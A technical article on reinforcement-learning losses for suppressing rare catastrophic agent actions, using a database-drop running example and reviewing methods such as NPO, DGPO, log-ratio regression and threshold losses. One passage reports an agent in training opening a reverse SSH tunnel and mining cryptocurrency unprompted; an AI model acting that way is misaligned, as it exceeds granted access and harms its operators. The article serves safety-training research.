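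| Agent's starting policy | 1 | −1 | −0.002 |

With the starting policy as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, five recorded drops bring the probability below one in a billion, compared with four for unweighted training. Each update points in the same direction as before, so squeezing is no milder, and the agent ends up asking the user in only about 2% of decisions.

NPO's push never quite ends. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that in a simple logistic model where the examples barely overlap, the distance from the initial parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The softmax example behaves similarly. If the other logits stay fixed, 1,000 recorded drops lower the drop's logit by 1,000 under gradient ascent and by about 53 under NPO with $\beta = 0.1$. But lowering the logit by 53 already takes the probability to about $10^{-29}$,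 so NPO slows the excessive decrease but doesn't prevent it.

Their main experiments tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget some of the 200 fictitious authors it had learned about from TOFU, a set of questions and answers. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those authors (a p-value above 0.05). When forgetting 10% of the authors, only methods based on NPO passed this test, and NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors also preserved most of the model's general ability. When forgetting 1%, gradient ascent reached its best result after six updates, then deteriorated drastically.

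These results are good evidence that a fading weight prevents collapse on fixed data, and recorded database drops are fixed data too. But the TOFU model had just been trained to give the answers it was then meant to forget, while the agent almost never drops the database to begin with.

### DGPO and vanishing probabilities

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, wanted to keep a gradient on tokens that PPO clips without letting it persist at full strength. Their method, DGPO, replaces the hard clip with a decaying weight. For a bad token with a ratio below $1 - \varepsilon$, the weight is

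$$\frac{r^{\,n+1}}{(1 - \varepsilon)^n}\,A$$

where $n$ is a positive integer. At the bound itself this equals $rA$, the ordinary importance weight, so there is no jump.

Fu and colleagues argue that a constant weight on the gradient of $\log \pi$ is dangerous for unlikely tokens. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, a constant weight of 0.8 is equivalent to a weight of $0.8/\pi$ on the gradient of the probability itself. That weight is 800,000 for a token with a probability of one in a million, and 800 million for one in a billion. They conclude that the less likely a token is, the more disproportionately training penalises it.

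This leaves out the token's own logit, where the push stays at about 0.8, as does Karaman and colleagues' explanation of their collapse. Xi and colleagues also warn of a gradient explosion because $\log \pi$ goes to minus infinity, but that makes the loss diverge, not its gradient on the logit.

DGPO shrinks the push far too much for the recorded drop. With $n = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight is $-0.000002^2/0.8 = -5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is 400,000 times smaller than under plain importance weighting.

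The experiments are more useful for judging floors. Fu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with 16 updates per batch and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Weight on a clipped bad token | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 48.4% | 58.9% |
| CISPO | 0.8 | 47.8% | 59.3% |
| GPPO | 0.8 | 45.6% | 55.0% |
| CE-GPPO | 0.6 | 49.2% | 59.0% |
| DGPO | Decaying | 52.7% | 62.0% |

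All three methods with a constant floor eventually collapsed. GPPO was stable in Su and colleagues' own runs, which made half as many updates on each batch. This fits the explanation that reusing data makes a floor dangerous, although the models and other settings also differed. Besides treating bad tokens differently, DGPO changes the weight on good tokens with high ratios, and the paper attributes much of the improvement in accuracy to that change.

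Fu and colleagues also rank GPPO's gradient as less biased than GRPO's for clipped bad tokens. The unbiased weight is the ratio $r$, while GPPO's weight is 0.8 and GRPO's is 0, so the ranking is correct only when $r$ is above 0.4. For the recorded drop, $r$ is 0.000002, which is much closer to GRPO's weight. Low bias is also the wrong goal for a developer who wants a larger gradient than the tiny one that expected reward gives.

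### Regression on the log-ratio

A loss can also specify how far the probability should move. Log-ratio regression minimises

$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a \mid s)} - A\Big)^2$$

Apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb, the weight is

$$A - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a \mid s)}$$

The push stops when the log-ratio reaches $A/\beta$, and it reverses if the log-ratio goes past that value.

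The target comes from maximising expected reward with the KL penalty described earlier, taking the anchor as the reference policy. The best policy multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the model's starting policy as a fixed anchor in their method, A*-PO. Before training, they estimate the baseline from eight of the starting policy's responses to each prompt:

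$$V^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{anchor}}}\big[e^{R(a)/\beta}\big]$$

The advantage is then $A = R - V^*$. If the estimate of $V^*$ is exact, the best policy makes the loss zero on every action, so it minimises the loss wherever the data came from.

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) apply the same regression to old rollouts. In their method, OAPL, the anchor is the older copy of the model that generated the data. In the mathematics experiments, they replaced this copy with the current model every 50 updates and discarded the old data. OAPL did better than GRPO with importance sampling on three mathematics competitions and remained stable when they replaced the copy only every 100 updates. On programming, with a lag of about 400 updates, it matched the DeepCoder model while using about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000.

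A developer who follows OAPL's rule with red-team data would use the red team's policy as the anchor, and this is a trap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $A = -1$, the target log-ratio is −10. But the recorded drop's log-ratio is already $\ln 0.000002 = -13.1$, which is below the target. Its weight is

$$-1 - 0.1 \times (-13.1) = +0.31$$

so training on an example of a catastrophe makes the catastrophe more likely. The push ends at a probability of $0.5 \times e^{-10} = 0.000023$, about 23 times where it started.

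| Anchor policy | β | Initial push on the drop | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 0.1 | +0.31 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Red team | 0.001 | −0.99 | About 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Agent's starting policy | 0.1 | −1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Agent's starting policy | 0.145 | −1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Agent's starting policy | 0.001 | −1 | About 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ |

With the red team as the anchor, the reversal happens for any $\beta$ above $1/13.1 = 0.076$. Brantley and colleagues and Ritter and colleagues both used 0.001 in the regression, which avoids the reversal. But the target log-ratio is then −1,000, so in practice the push has no end. (Both used a much larger value, 0.5 or 1, to estimate the baseline.)

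If the anchor is the agent's starting policy, the log-ratio starts at 0 and the loss lowers the drop's probability for any $\beta$. The developer can choose the final probability by setting $\beta$. For example, $\beta = 1/\ln 1000 \approx 0.145$ lowers it from one in a million to one in a billion. If the data also contains the safe actions with an advantage of 0, the squeezing is temporary, as with the KL penalty.

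This works only if the anchor stays fixed. If the developer refreshes it, as in OAPL, each refresh multiplies the target by $e^{-1/\beta}$ again.

The size of the push also depends on using recorded data. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) points out that the gradient of a squared log-ratio, averaged over the model's own samples, equals the gradient of a KL divergence. In the agent's own rollouts, a drop would occur once in a million decisions, so the average push would again contain the factor $\pi$.

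### The policy that log-ratio regression aims at

When the anchor also supplied the data, training does not generally converge to the exponential formula above. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the policy it does aim at. Let $\rho$ be the final probability of an action divided by its probability under the anchor. Then

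$$\log \rho + \lambda \rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where the same constant $\lambda$ applies to every action in the state and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of $w e^w$.

If $\lambda$ is 0, this is the exponential formula. If $\lambda$ is positive, very good actions gain much less probability. For $A/\beta = 6$, the exponential formula multiplies the action's probability by 403, but with $\lambda = 1$ the factor is 4.5. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, because it keeps the policy from depending too heavily on a few high-scoring samples. A negative $\lambda$ has the opposite effect and makes training unstable. The sign of $\lambda$ depends on the baseline, since $\lambda$ is positive only if the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ under the anchor exceeds 1.

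Pessimism barely changes $\rho$ for bad actions. At $A/\beta = -10$, $\lambda\rho$ is negligible, so $\rho$ is $e^{-10}$ with either formula. With the red team as the anchor and advantages of −1 for the drop and 0 for the safe actions, $\lambda$ is −0.35, and the target policy still drops the database with probability 0.000023. Including the safe actions in the data therefore doesn't remove the trap.

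The baseline that Sakhi and colleagues recommend would make it worse. They use $A = R - \bar{R} + \beta$, where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward, because this guarantees a $\lambda$ of at least 1. The red team's mean reward is −0.5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the drop's advantage is only −0.4. With these values, the equation gives a policy that drops the database in about 0.9% of decisions, nearly 9,000 times the agent's current rate. If the agent's starting policy were both the anchor and the source of data, the same rule would give a drop probability of about $10^{-10}$. Sakhi and colleagues meant the baseline for learning from an older copy of the same model, and it suits that purpose.

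Sakhi and colleagues compared the two baselines by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three values of $\beta$ and with data up to 256 updates old. Their version remained stable in every setting, while OAPL collapsed or became unstable when $\beta$ was small or the data was old. This doesn't contradict the stable runs that Ritter and colleagues reported, because the comparison used one $\beta$ for both the baseline and the regression. Sakhi and colleagues explain that the larger separate value in the original runs moves $\lambda$ back towards the stable range.

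*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) instead fits the probabilities within a group of candidates to an explicit target. The target multiplies each candidate's old probability by $e^{u}$, where $u$ is its standardised score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The push on a candidate is the target probability minus the current one, so it is zero when they match. If the group is the four actions in the running example, the drop's target is about a tenth of its current probability. The push is only −0.0000009 because both probabilities are tiny. The method pushes much harder on rare good actions, whose targets can be far above their current probabilities.

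### A loss with a threshold

Log-ratio regression sets the end point indirectly, through $\beta$, the advantage and the anchor. A threshold loss states it directly:

$$\max\big(0,\; \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \tau\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the highest acceptable probability. While $\pi$ is above $\tau$, the push on the action's logit is $-(1 - \pi)$, as in unweighted training. Below $\tau$, the loss and its gradient are zero. If later training raises $\pi$ above $\tau$ again and the example is still in the data, the full push returns.

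With $\tau = 10^{-9}$ and a learning rate of 1, the drop gets a push of −1 from each of the first four recorded examples and none after that. If training on other tasks later raised its probability to 0.00001, the push would again be about −1, compared with −0.00002 under importance weighting. Stopping the push at the threshold prevents further squeezing, but it doesn't restore the probability that safe actions lost in the first four updates.

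The closest published loss is in *H2DF* (2026), which deals with unlearning. It replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve, so that the weight is

$$-\sigma\Big(\frac{\log \pi - \log \tau}{T}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $T$ sets the width of the transition. With $T = 1$, the drop's push is −0.999 at the start, −0.5 at the threshold and −0.001 a thousand times below it. An optional second term raises the probability again if it falls too far. This makes sense for text that should look merely unfamiliar, but a developer has no obvious reason to restore the probability of a catastrophe.

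NPO has the same form, with a weight of $-2\sigma(\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. This is twice the smooth threshold weight with $\tau = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $T = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the transition is so wide that the push continues far below the reference probability. Replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a chosen $\tau$ and raising $\beta$ to 1 would turn NPO into a threshold loss whose push ends at a fairly definite point. This equivalence follows from the formulas, but no experiment has applied it to rare actions.

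| Loss | Push at 10⁻⁶ | Push at 10⁻⁹ | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −10⁻⁶ | −10⁻⁹ | Fades with π |
| LUFFY's shaping, γ = 0.1 | −10⁻⁵ | −10⁻⁸ | Fades with π |
| DGPO, n = 1 | −5 × 10⁻¹² | −5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Fades with π² |
| NPO, red team as reference, β = 0.1 | −0.42 | −0.24 | Fades very slowly |
| Log-ratio regression, red team as anchor, β = 0.1 | +0.31 | +1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, from below |
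| Log-ratio regression, starting policy as anchor, β = 0.1 | −1 | −0.31 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Threshold loss, τ = 10⁻⁹ | −1 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |

A threshold on $\log \pi$ is weak when the agent almost always takes the bad action. At a probability of 0.99, the push on the action's logit is only −0.01. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) avoids a similar problem by using the margin between the unwanted token's logit and those of its main competitors. It shows that capping the token's probability among those competitors at $\tau$ is equivalent to capping the margin at $\log(\tau/(1-\tau))$. If the margin is computed over all actions, the loss pushes the action's own logit down by 1 at any probability above the cap. The two losses are nearly identical for the database drop, but the margin would help in an unusual context where the agent had become almost certain to take that action.

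The threshold must also apply to the right quantity. *BLADE* (2026) stops training on a token once the entropy of the model's predictions reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. This works for facts that the model should be unsure about, but it would be dangerous in the running example. If the required fraction were 90%, any policy over the four actions would have to drop the database at least 5% of the time.

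### Choosing the threshold

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines successful unlearning as keeping the probability of revealing forbidden knowledge below a small tolerance. For an agent, the tolerance can come from the scale of deployment:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{acceptable expected number of drops}}{\text{expected number of visits to the decision}}$$

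For 0.1 expected database drops in 100 million visits, $\tau$ is $10^{-9}$. This limit applies to the total probability of dropping the database, so if 100 equally likely wordings of the command would do it, each would need a threshold of $10^{-11}$. For a command of several tokens, the loss should use the sum of their log-probabilities, since an average over a long response would mostly measure the harmless text.

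The starting model is a poor source for the threshold, because its probability is what the developer wants to reduce. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a version of this problem. It sets a target margin for each token using an anchor model, preferably one trained without the unwanted data. The loss was largely inactive when the anchor was the model before unlearning. *H2DF* instead combines a minimum change from the original model with the typical loss on similar text that the model never saw in training. The equivalent for an agent might be the probability of an equally destructive command that nothing in the context suggests, though this is untested.

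A lower threshold isn't always better. *FaLW* (2026) argues that unlearning methods without a proper stopping condition drive the probability of an example too low, since even a model that never saw the example would give it some probability. But *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, which aims to stop models from relearning what they have forgotten, argues that training must keep pushing the probability down after it has become small. Plain gradient ascent did this but ruined the model within tens of steps, so the paper uses a smooth threshold at a lower margin.

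There is little evidence on how precise $\tau$ must be. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) stopped unlearning in speech recognition when the error rate on the unwanted data reached 75%. Thresholds between 60% and 80% often selected nearly the same model, because the error rate jumped through this range within a single pass over the data. In the softmax example, the drop's log-probability falls steadily, so a threshold ten times lower would take one or two more recorded drops to reach at a learning rate of 1. Some safety margin is still sensible, because the probabilities that training software and inference engines compute differ most for rare tokens.

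## Combining on-policy training with a separate term for catastrophic examples

A threshold loss pushes the probability of a recorded database drop down to a chosen level, but it teaches the agent nothing about migrating databases. For that, the agent still needs ordinary training on its own rollouts. A mixed objective adds the two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{rollouts}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{recorded}}(\theta)$$

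The first term is the usual PPO or GRPO loss, with advantages computed only from the agent's own rollouts. The second term averages a bounded loss, such as the threshold loss, over the recorded catastrophic examples. This term has no importance ratio, so PPO's clipping does not apply to it.

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the rollouts push the drop's logit down by 0.000001 on average, and the recorded drops push it down by 0.01 until the drop's probability reaches the threshold of one in a billion. Mixing on-policy data into V-trace did not have this effect, because the recorded drops kept their tiny importance weight.

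No published study appears to have tested this objective on catastrophic agent actions. The closest experiments either add unwanted trajectories to an agent's rollout groups or limit the influence of negative examples in ordinary agent training.

### Recorded examples inside a rollout group

Adding the recorded drop to a GRPO group as if the agent had produced it would be simpler, but it would change the advantage of every other response, because GRPO would include the drop's reward in the group's mean and standard deviation.

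A group of eight might contain seven of the agent's own rollouts and one recorded drop. Four of the agent's rollouts complete the migration and earn a reward of 1, and the other three fail harmlessly and earn 0.

| Group | Each success | Each harmless failure | Recorded drop | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rollouts alone | +0.87 | −1.15 | – | 2.02 |
| With a drop that earns −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
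| With a drop that earns −10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| With a drop that earns −1,000,000 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.000003 |

If the penalty is larger than 4, the group's mean reward is below zero and the harmless failures get a positive advantage. If the red team's probability is in the denominator of the ratio, PPO also clips the update that would make the recorded example less likely. That example then contributes no gradient, but it still distorts the other seven updates by lowering the group's mean.

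Part of the distortion averages out. Adding the same amount to every fresh rollout's advantage doesn't change the average update, but it makes each update noisier, because training reinforces whatever the agent happened to sample. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary GRPO, where a group mean that happens to be too low can give a mediocre response a positive advantage. The smaller gap between success and failure does not average out, so the agent learns the task more slowly.

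*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem with GiRPO, which adds unwanted trajectories to the group but computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the real rollouts only. It also caps the size of the unwanted trajectory's negative advantage. In the paper's example, four rollouts have a reward of 10 and the unwanted trajectory has a reward of 9.9. Ordinary GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of +0.5 each and the unwanted trajectory −2. GiRPO gives them 0 and −0.1, so the rollouts get the same update as they would without the unwanted trajectory.

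GiRPO is therefore close to a mixed objective, with the cap of 0.1 acting as $\lambda$. As in PPO with a fresh copy of the agent in the denominator, clipping would not remove the training signal from a recorded drop. The drop would get a push of −0.1, but the push would have no end point.

Shi and Wang tested GiRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They report that the agents stopped reproducing the chosen trajectories without losing task success, and that GiRPO outperformed unlearning methods designed for factual knowledge.

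These results apply only partly to a database drop. One of the two measures counts a trajectory as reproduced only if every action matches, so it would miss an agent that changed one early step and then dropped the database. The other measure, a language model's judgement of similarity, can catch partial matches. GiRPO also deliberately penalises the whole trajectory, because the unwanted action in its motivating example, running a microwave, is legitimate in other tasks. In the 200-token recording, this would penalise the 199 harmless tokens along with the drop.

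*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) reports that a similar mixture harmed a model trained on its own corrected errors. Adding these constructed trajectories to the original group made the advantages of wrong answers more negative. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the model learned to write shorter responses, its entropy collapsed and its performance fell. To avoid this, the paper puts the constructed trajectories in a separate group with its own loss term.

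### The size of λ, the share of the batch and gradient limits

A threshold loss lowers the probability of a catastrophic example until it reaches the threshold, and $\lambda$ controls how fast this happens. A small $\lambda$, like a low floor on the importance weight, gives the rest of training more chance to correct side effects.

$\lambda$ can also be too small. Suppose training on other tasks raises the drop's logit by 0.001 per update. The drop's probability would keep rising with $\lambda = 0.0005$ despite the recorded examples, whereas $\lambda = 0.01$ would be enough for the loss to push it back each time it crossed the threshold. The smallest $\lambda$ that reliably holds the probability down is therefore a sensible starting point.

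The way the software averages the loss determines how the recorded examples' share of the batch affects training. Averaging the two terms separately makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret, because the number of recorded drops doesn't change the average push. A hundred drops give the same average push as ten, but with less noise and across more situations. If the software averages everything together, a batch with 990 rollout decisions and 10 recorded drops gives a push of −0.01 without any $\lambda$, and doubling the number of drops nearly doubles the push.

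Gradient clipping can also weaken what the agent learns from its rollouts if the recorded examples' gradient is large. Training software usually shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, often 1. Suppose the rollouts' gradient has length 0.5 and the recorded examples' gradient has length 5 at right angles to it. Their sum has length 5.02, so clipping divides both by about 5, and the agent loses 80% of that update's learning about its tasks. If the developer first limits the recorded examples' gradient to a length of 0.1, the sum has length 0.51 and the rollouts keep their full effect. The case for this separate limit rests on arithmetic, not on an experiment with catastrophic examples.

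### A safe action for the same state

A threshold doesn't undo the squeezing from the first few pushes. Ordinary training on the rollouts doesn't undo it either, because all three safe actions in the running example earn the same reward. Training on a safe action recorded in the same state can move the removed probability toward that action.

If the loss raises the log-probability of asking and lowers that of the drop with equal weight, the shared denominator of the softmax cancels:

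$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_b}\big[\log \pi(\text{ask} \mid s) - \log \pi(\text{drop} \mid s)\big] = \mathbf{1}[b = \text{ask}] - \mathbf{1}[b = \text{drop}]$$

The logit for asking rises by 1, the logit for the drop falls by 1, and the other two don't change. This table shows the policy after four recorded drops at a learning rate of 1, for different weights on the safe example.

| Safe example with each drop | Back up | Ask | Check | Drop | Entropy |
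|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.75 |
| None | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.28% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |
| Ask, weight 0.3 | 75% | 24% | 0.8% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.59 |
| Ask, weight 1 | 4.9% | 94.8% | 0.35% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.22 |

With a weight of 0.3, the agent asks the user about as often as it originally did. With a weight of 1, it asks almost every time, which is safe but annoying. Even the smaller weight would eventually make the agent ask too often if training on the safe example continued after the drop in the catastrophic action's probability had reached its threshold, so the developer should stop training on both examples at the same time. Alternatively, the data could contain all the safe actions in the agent's usual proportions, so that imitating them after the threshold would restore the original mix.

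Two recent papers show how to obtain such pairs. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) starts from a harmful goal, such as deleting the root directory, and splits it into requests that look harmless one at a time. It runs the agent on these requests, keeps the history up to the last one, and pairs that history with an audited safe action. It discards any history where the harm has already happened, since no next action could prevent it. *SafeMCP* (2026) starts from harmless trajectories instead. It finds important decisions in them and alters those decisions so that the agent makes a power-seeking tool call, which gives a safe and an unsafe continuation of the same history. The paper trains a separate safeguard on these pairs, but a developer could also train the agent on such pairs.

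In both cases, the safe and unsafe versions are identical up to the decision. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents with this shared part masked out of the update, so only the tokens after the two versions diverge get a gradient. The same mask would keep training from penalizing the harmless inspection that precedes a recorded drop.

Shi and colleagues also warn that penalising failures spreads probability across the vocabulary and raises entropy, but entropy falls in the table above. This is because their warning concerns wrong tokens that the model strongly favours, while the drop is rare enough for squeezing to dominate.

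### Agent training that restrains negative examples

Most work on training agents with off-policy data aims to raise task scores. These methods increase the influence of good examples and limit the influence of bad ones, which would weaken or remove the signal from a recorded drop unless the drop had a separate term.

*Succeed or Learn Slowly* provides the clearest comparison. Its method, SoLS, gives good actions their full importance-weighted update, but updates on a bad action only when its importance ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio for bad actions. The researchers first finetuned Llama 3 8B on human demonstrations of phone use, then trained it for 15,000 episodes in an Android emulator. Each update used 100 new steps and 50 replayed steps from earlier successes. They measured success on 80 AndroidWorld benchmark tasks.

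| Method | Treatment of bad actions | Replayed successes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning only | – | – | 22.1% |
| PPO | Usual clip | No | 28.3% |
| A2C | Full update | Yes | 32.1% |
| DigiRL | Left out | Yes | 38.8% |
| SoLS | Update only for ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes | 51.3% |

A2C and SoLS treat good actions identically, so the 19-point gap between them is good evidence that unrestrained negative updates can damage an agent. The paper attributes the damage to how lowering the probability of a bad action's tokens raises the probability of other tokens that make no sense as phone commands. But DigiRL, which left out bad actions, also did much worse than SoLS. Negative examples close to the agent's own behaviour therefore seem useful, although DigiRL differs from SoLS in other ways.

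SoLS would give the recorded drop no gradient, and its replay buffer holds only successes. According to the paper, SoLS cannot learn to succeed at tasks that need interactions that neither the initial policy nor its exploration produces. For the database agent, the cut-off could still protect the rollout term while a separate loss trained the agent on the recorded drops.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a 30-billion-parameter agent for programming and command-line work. It follows TOPR in limiting the weight to between 0 and 1 for bad examples only. Instead of one ratio per token or per response, it uses the geometric mean over a chunk, which is a stretch of text that usually ends in a tool call. Suppose a recorded drop is a chunk of 20 tokens, one of which has a ratio of 0.000002 while the others have ratios of 1. The chunk's weight is

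$$0.000002^{1/20} = 0.52$$

A recorded drop with a reward of −1 would therefore keep about half of its full weight, far more than with TOPR's ratio for the whole response. The weight would still be 0.37 when the drop's probability had fallen to one in a billion. But ROME discounts the final reward for earlier chunks, so if the user discovered the loss several steps later, the drop would be penalized less than the ordinary steps after it.

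The same work describes unsafe actions an agent took during training. Cloud firewall alerts showed attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team matched the alert times to episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, which can let someone connect to a machine from outside despite its firewall. It had also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though no task prompt had asked for either action.

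The team responded by collecting examples of safety and security problems and building a red-teaming system that inserted them into ordinary tasks. For instance, a code-editing task might steer the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced safe "golden" trajectories for these tasks, for supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. These trajectories provide safe actions for dangerous states, but *Let It Flow* does not describe a separate penalty on the recorded incidents. Its benchmarks cover tool use, general agent tasks and command-line tasks, so they do not measure how much the unsafe behaviour declined.

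ROME's training includes a mixed objective, though for a different purpose. On difficult tasks, the agent starts partway through an expert's trajectory and continues by itself. One loss term imitates the expert's part and another applies reinforcement learning to the agent's part, each with its own coefficient. The imitation term still provides a gradient when every attempt fails. Similarly, a separate term for recorded drops would provide a gradient for actions the agent never samples.

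Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, add one off-policy response to each group in mathematics training. It comes from an earlier checkpoint of the model and is always correct. They also replace both probabilities in PPO's ratio with blends of the model's probability and the checkpoint's:

$$r_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

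Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that generated the new rollouts, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier checkpoint, and $\alpha$ is the model's share of the blend. When training continued from the best checkpoint of an ordinary run, ARMOR raised the average mathematics score from 40.6% to 45.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the correct responses without the blended ratio kept training stable but gave smaller gains.

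The blended ratio would not rescue a recorded drop from a red team. With the red team as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the ratio starts at 1, so PPO doesn't clip the example. But only the small part of the numerator that contains $\pi$ has a gradient, and its weight is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.000001}{0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.000018$$

Huang and colleagues consider it critical to use only correct responses. Citing DeepSeek-AI, they say that negative responses drive the model away from the reference policy and make training less stable. When a response drops a database, the aim is to move the model away from the policy that produced it. Their warning is therefore about side effects and doesn't rule out a small, bounded update against that response.

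R3L gives successes more weight instead of limiting the influence of failures. In each group of eight trajectories, four are ordinary attempts. For the other four, the agent identifies where an attempt went wrong and retries from that point using its own advice, which is removed before training. R3L multiplies positive advantages by three and uses no importance weights. A separate supervised term maintains the agent's ability to diagnose its mistakes.

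With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the full R3L method scored 0.928 and GRPO scored 0.720. Removing the amplification lowered R3L's score to 0.881, and removing the mask on the shared part lowered it to 0.914. Adding only the amplification to GRPO raised its score to 0.807.

The factor of three has weaker support than the method as a whole. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum factor by comparing the total size of the negative and positive advantages, which they say ranges from about 1.2 to 3. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, so the two totals are equal and the formula always gives a minimum of 1. In their tests, a factor of seven did best on ALFWorld and worst on WebShop.

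### Agent safety without recorded negatives

On-policy training can make an agent much safer when its unsafe actions are common enough to sample. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with GRPO in simulated tool environments, with eight attempts per task. Of the 2,353 tasks, 2,000 were harmful, 235 were ambiguous and 118 were harmless. The reward came from a task-specific checklist covering tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness.

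The table gives the average risk over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and the score on a benchmark of ordinary tool calls.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, risk | Qwen3-8B, tool calls | Qwen3-14B, risk | Qwen3-14B, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7% | 83.7 | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| Finetuning on safe trajectories | 39.1% | 57.6 | 38.1% | 57.0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 37.6% | 60.7 | 11.8% | 0.2 |
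| On-policy, simple rules as reward | 24.2% | 80.8 | 26.4% | 81.2 |
| On-policy, RUBAS checklist | 15.9% | 79.5 | 24.8% | 82.5 |

The on-policy methods reduced risk much more than finetuning on safe trajectories did, and they kept most of the models' ability to use tools. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS reduced risk only from 37.1% to 28.2%, and training with the simple rules collapsed.

The DPO results suggest that training on recorded negatives is risky. The preferred and rejected responses were all sampled from Qwen3-8B, so they were off-policy for the other two models from the start. Training collapsed on both of those models, while on Qwen3-8B itself DPO damaged tool use but did not cause a complete collapse. Three models are too few to establish that the source of the data caused this difference, and the DPO runs had no separate on-policy term to preserve the agent's abilities.

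RUBAS does not show that on-policy training can deal with a one-in-a-million action. Three passes over its tasks produce about 56,000 attempts. If every attempt included one decision like the database migration, the chance of at least one drop would be about 5.5%. The original models, by contrast, failed in more than a third of cases on average, so GRPO had plenty of mistakes to compare with better attempts.

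*Self-ReSET* (2026) reuses unsafe behaviour that occurs during on-policy training. A monitoring model flags reasoning that has become unsafe, and a buffer stores the text up to that point so that the model being trained can practise recovering from it. For the database agent, a developer could start sandboxed rollouts from a recording, at the point just after the drop. The agent's own attempts would then provide examples of restoring a backup or hiding the data loss, without an importance weight on the drop. This would teach the agent to respond well to an accident, but the drop would still need a separate loss term.

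### Measuring success and harm

A developer should first check whether the recorded examples affect the model at all. Under PPO, every recorded drop has zero gradient, but this is easy to miss because the usual log reports the clipped share of all tokens. If ten of 10,000 tokens are recorded drops, clipping all ten adds only 0.1 percentage points to that share. For recorded negatives, the log should therefore separately report the share with zero gradient and the average weight. The average weight is needed because under V-trace no recorded drop has a gradient of exactly zero, but a weight of 0.000002 is too small to be useful.

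A rising clipped fraction in the agent's own rollouts is a different warning sign. Shi and colleagues saw it reach 30% in an unstable GRPO run on ALFWorld. The gradient norm jumped above 400 at around step 190, and the KL divergence from the reference policy exceeded 10 soon afterwards. The agent's reward stopped improving at about 0.4, while an agent trained with R3L reached about 0.9.

The main measure of success is the probability of catastrophic actions in states that were not in the training data. The developer can measure this by adding up the log-probabilities the model assigns to a destructive command's tokens in each held-out state. The test should include other wordings and other kinds of damage, such as deleting backups. If the log-probability falls from −13.8 to −20.7 in the training states but stays at −13.8 elsewhere, the agent has only learned to avoid particular examples.

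Averaging these log-probabilities can hide the worst cases. Suppose the drop has a probability of one in a million in nine held-out states and 1% in a tenth. If training reduces the first nine a thousandfold and leaves the tenth unchanged, the average log-probability falls by 6.2, which looks like a large improvement. But the expected number of drops falls by less than 0.1%, because nearly all of them come from the tenth state. The average probability and the highest probability would both show that the risk has barely changed.

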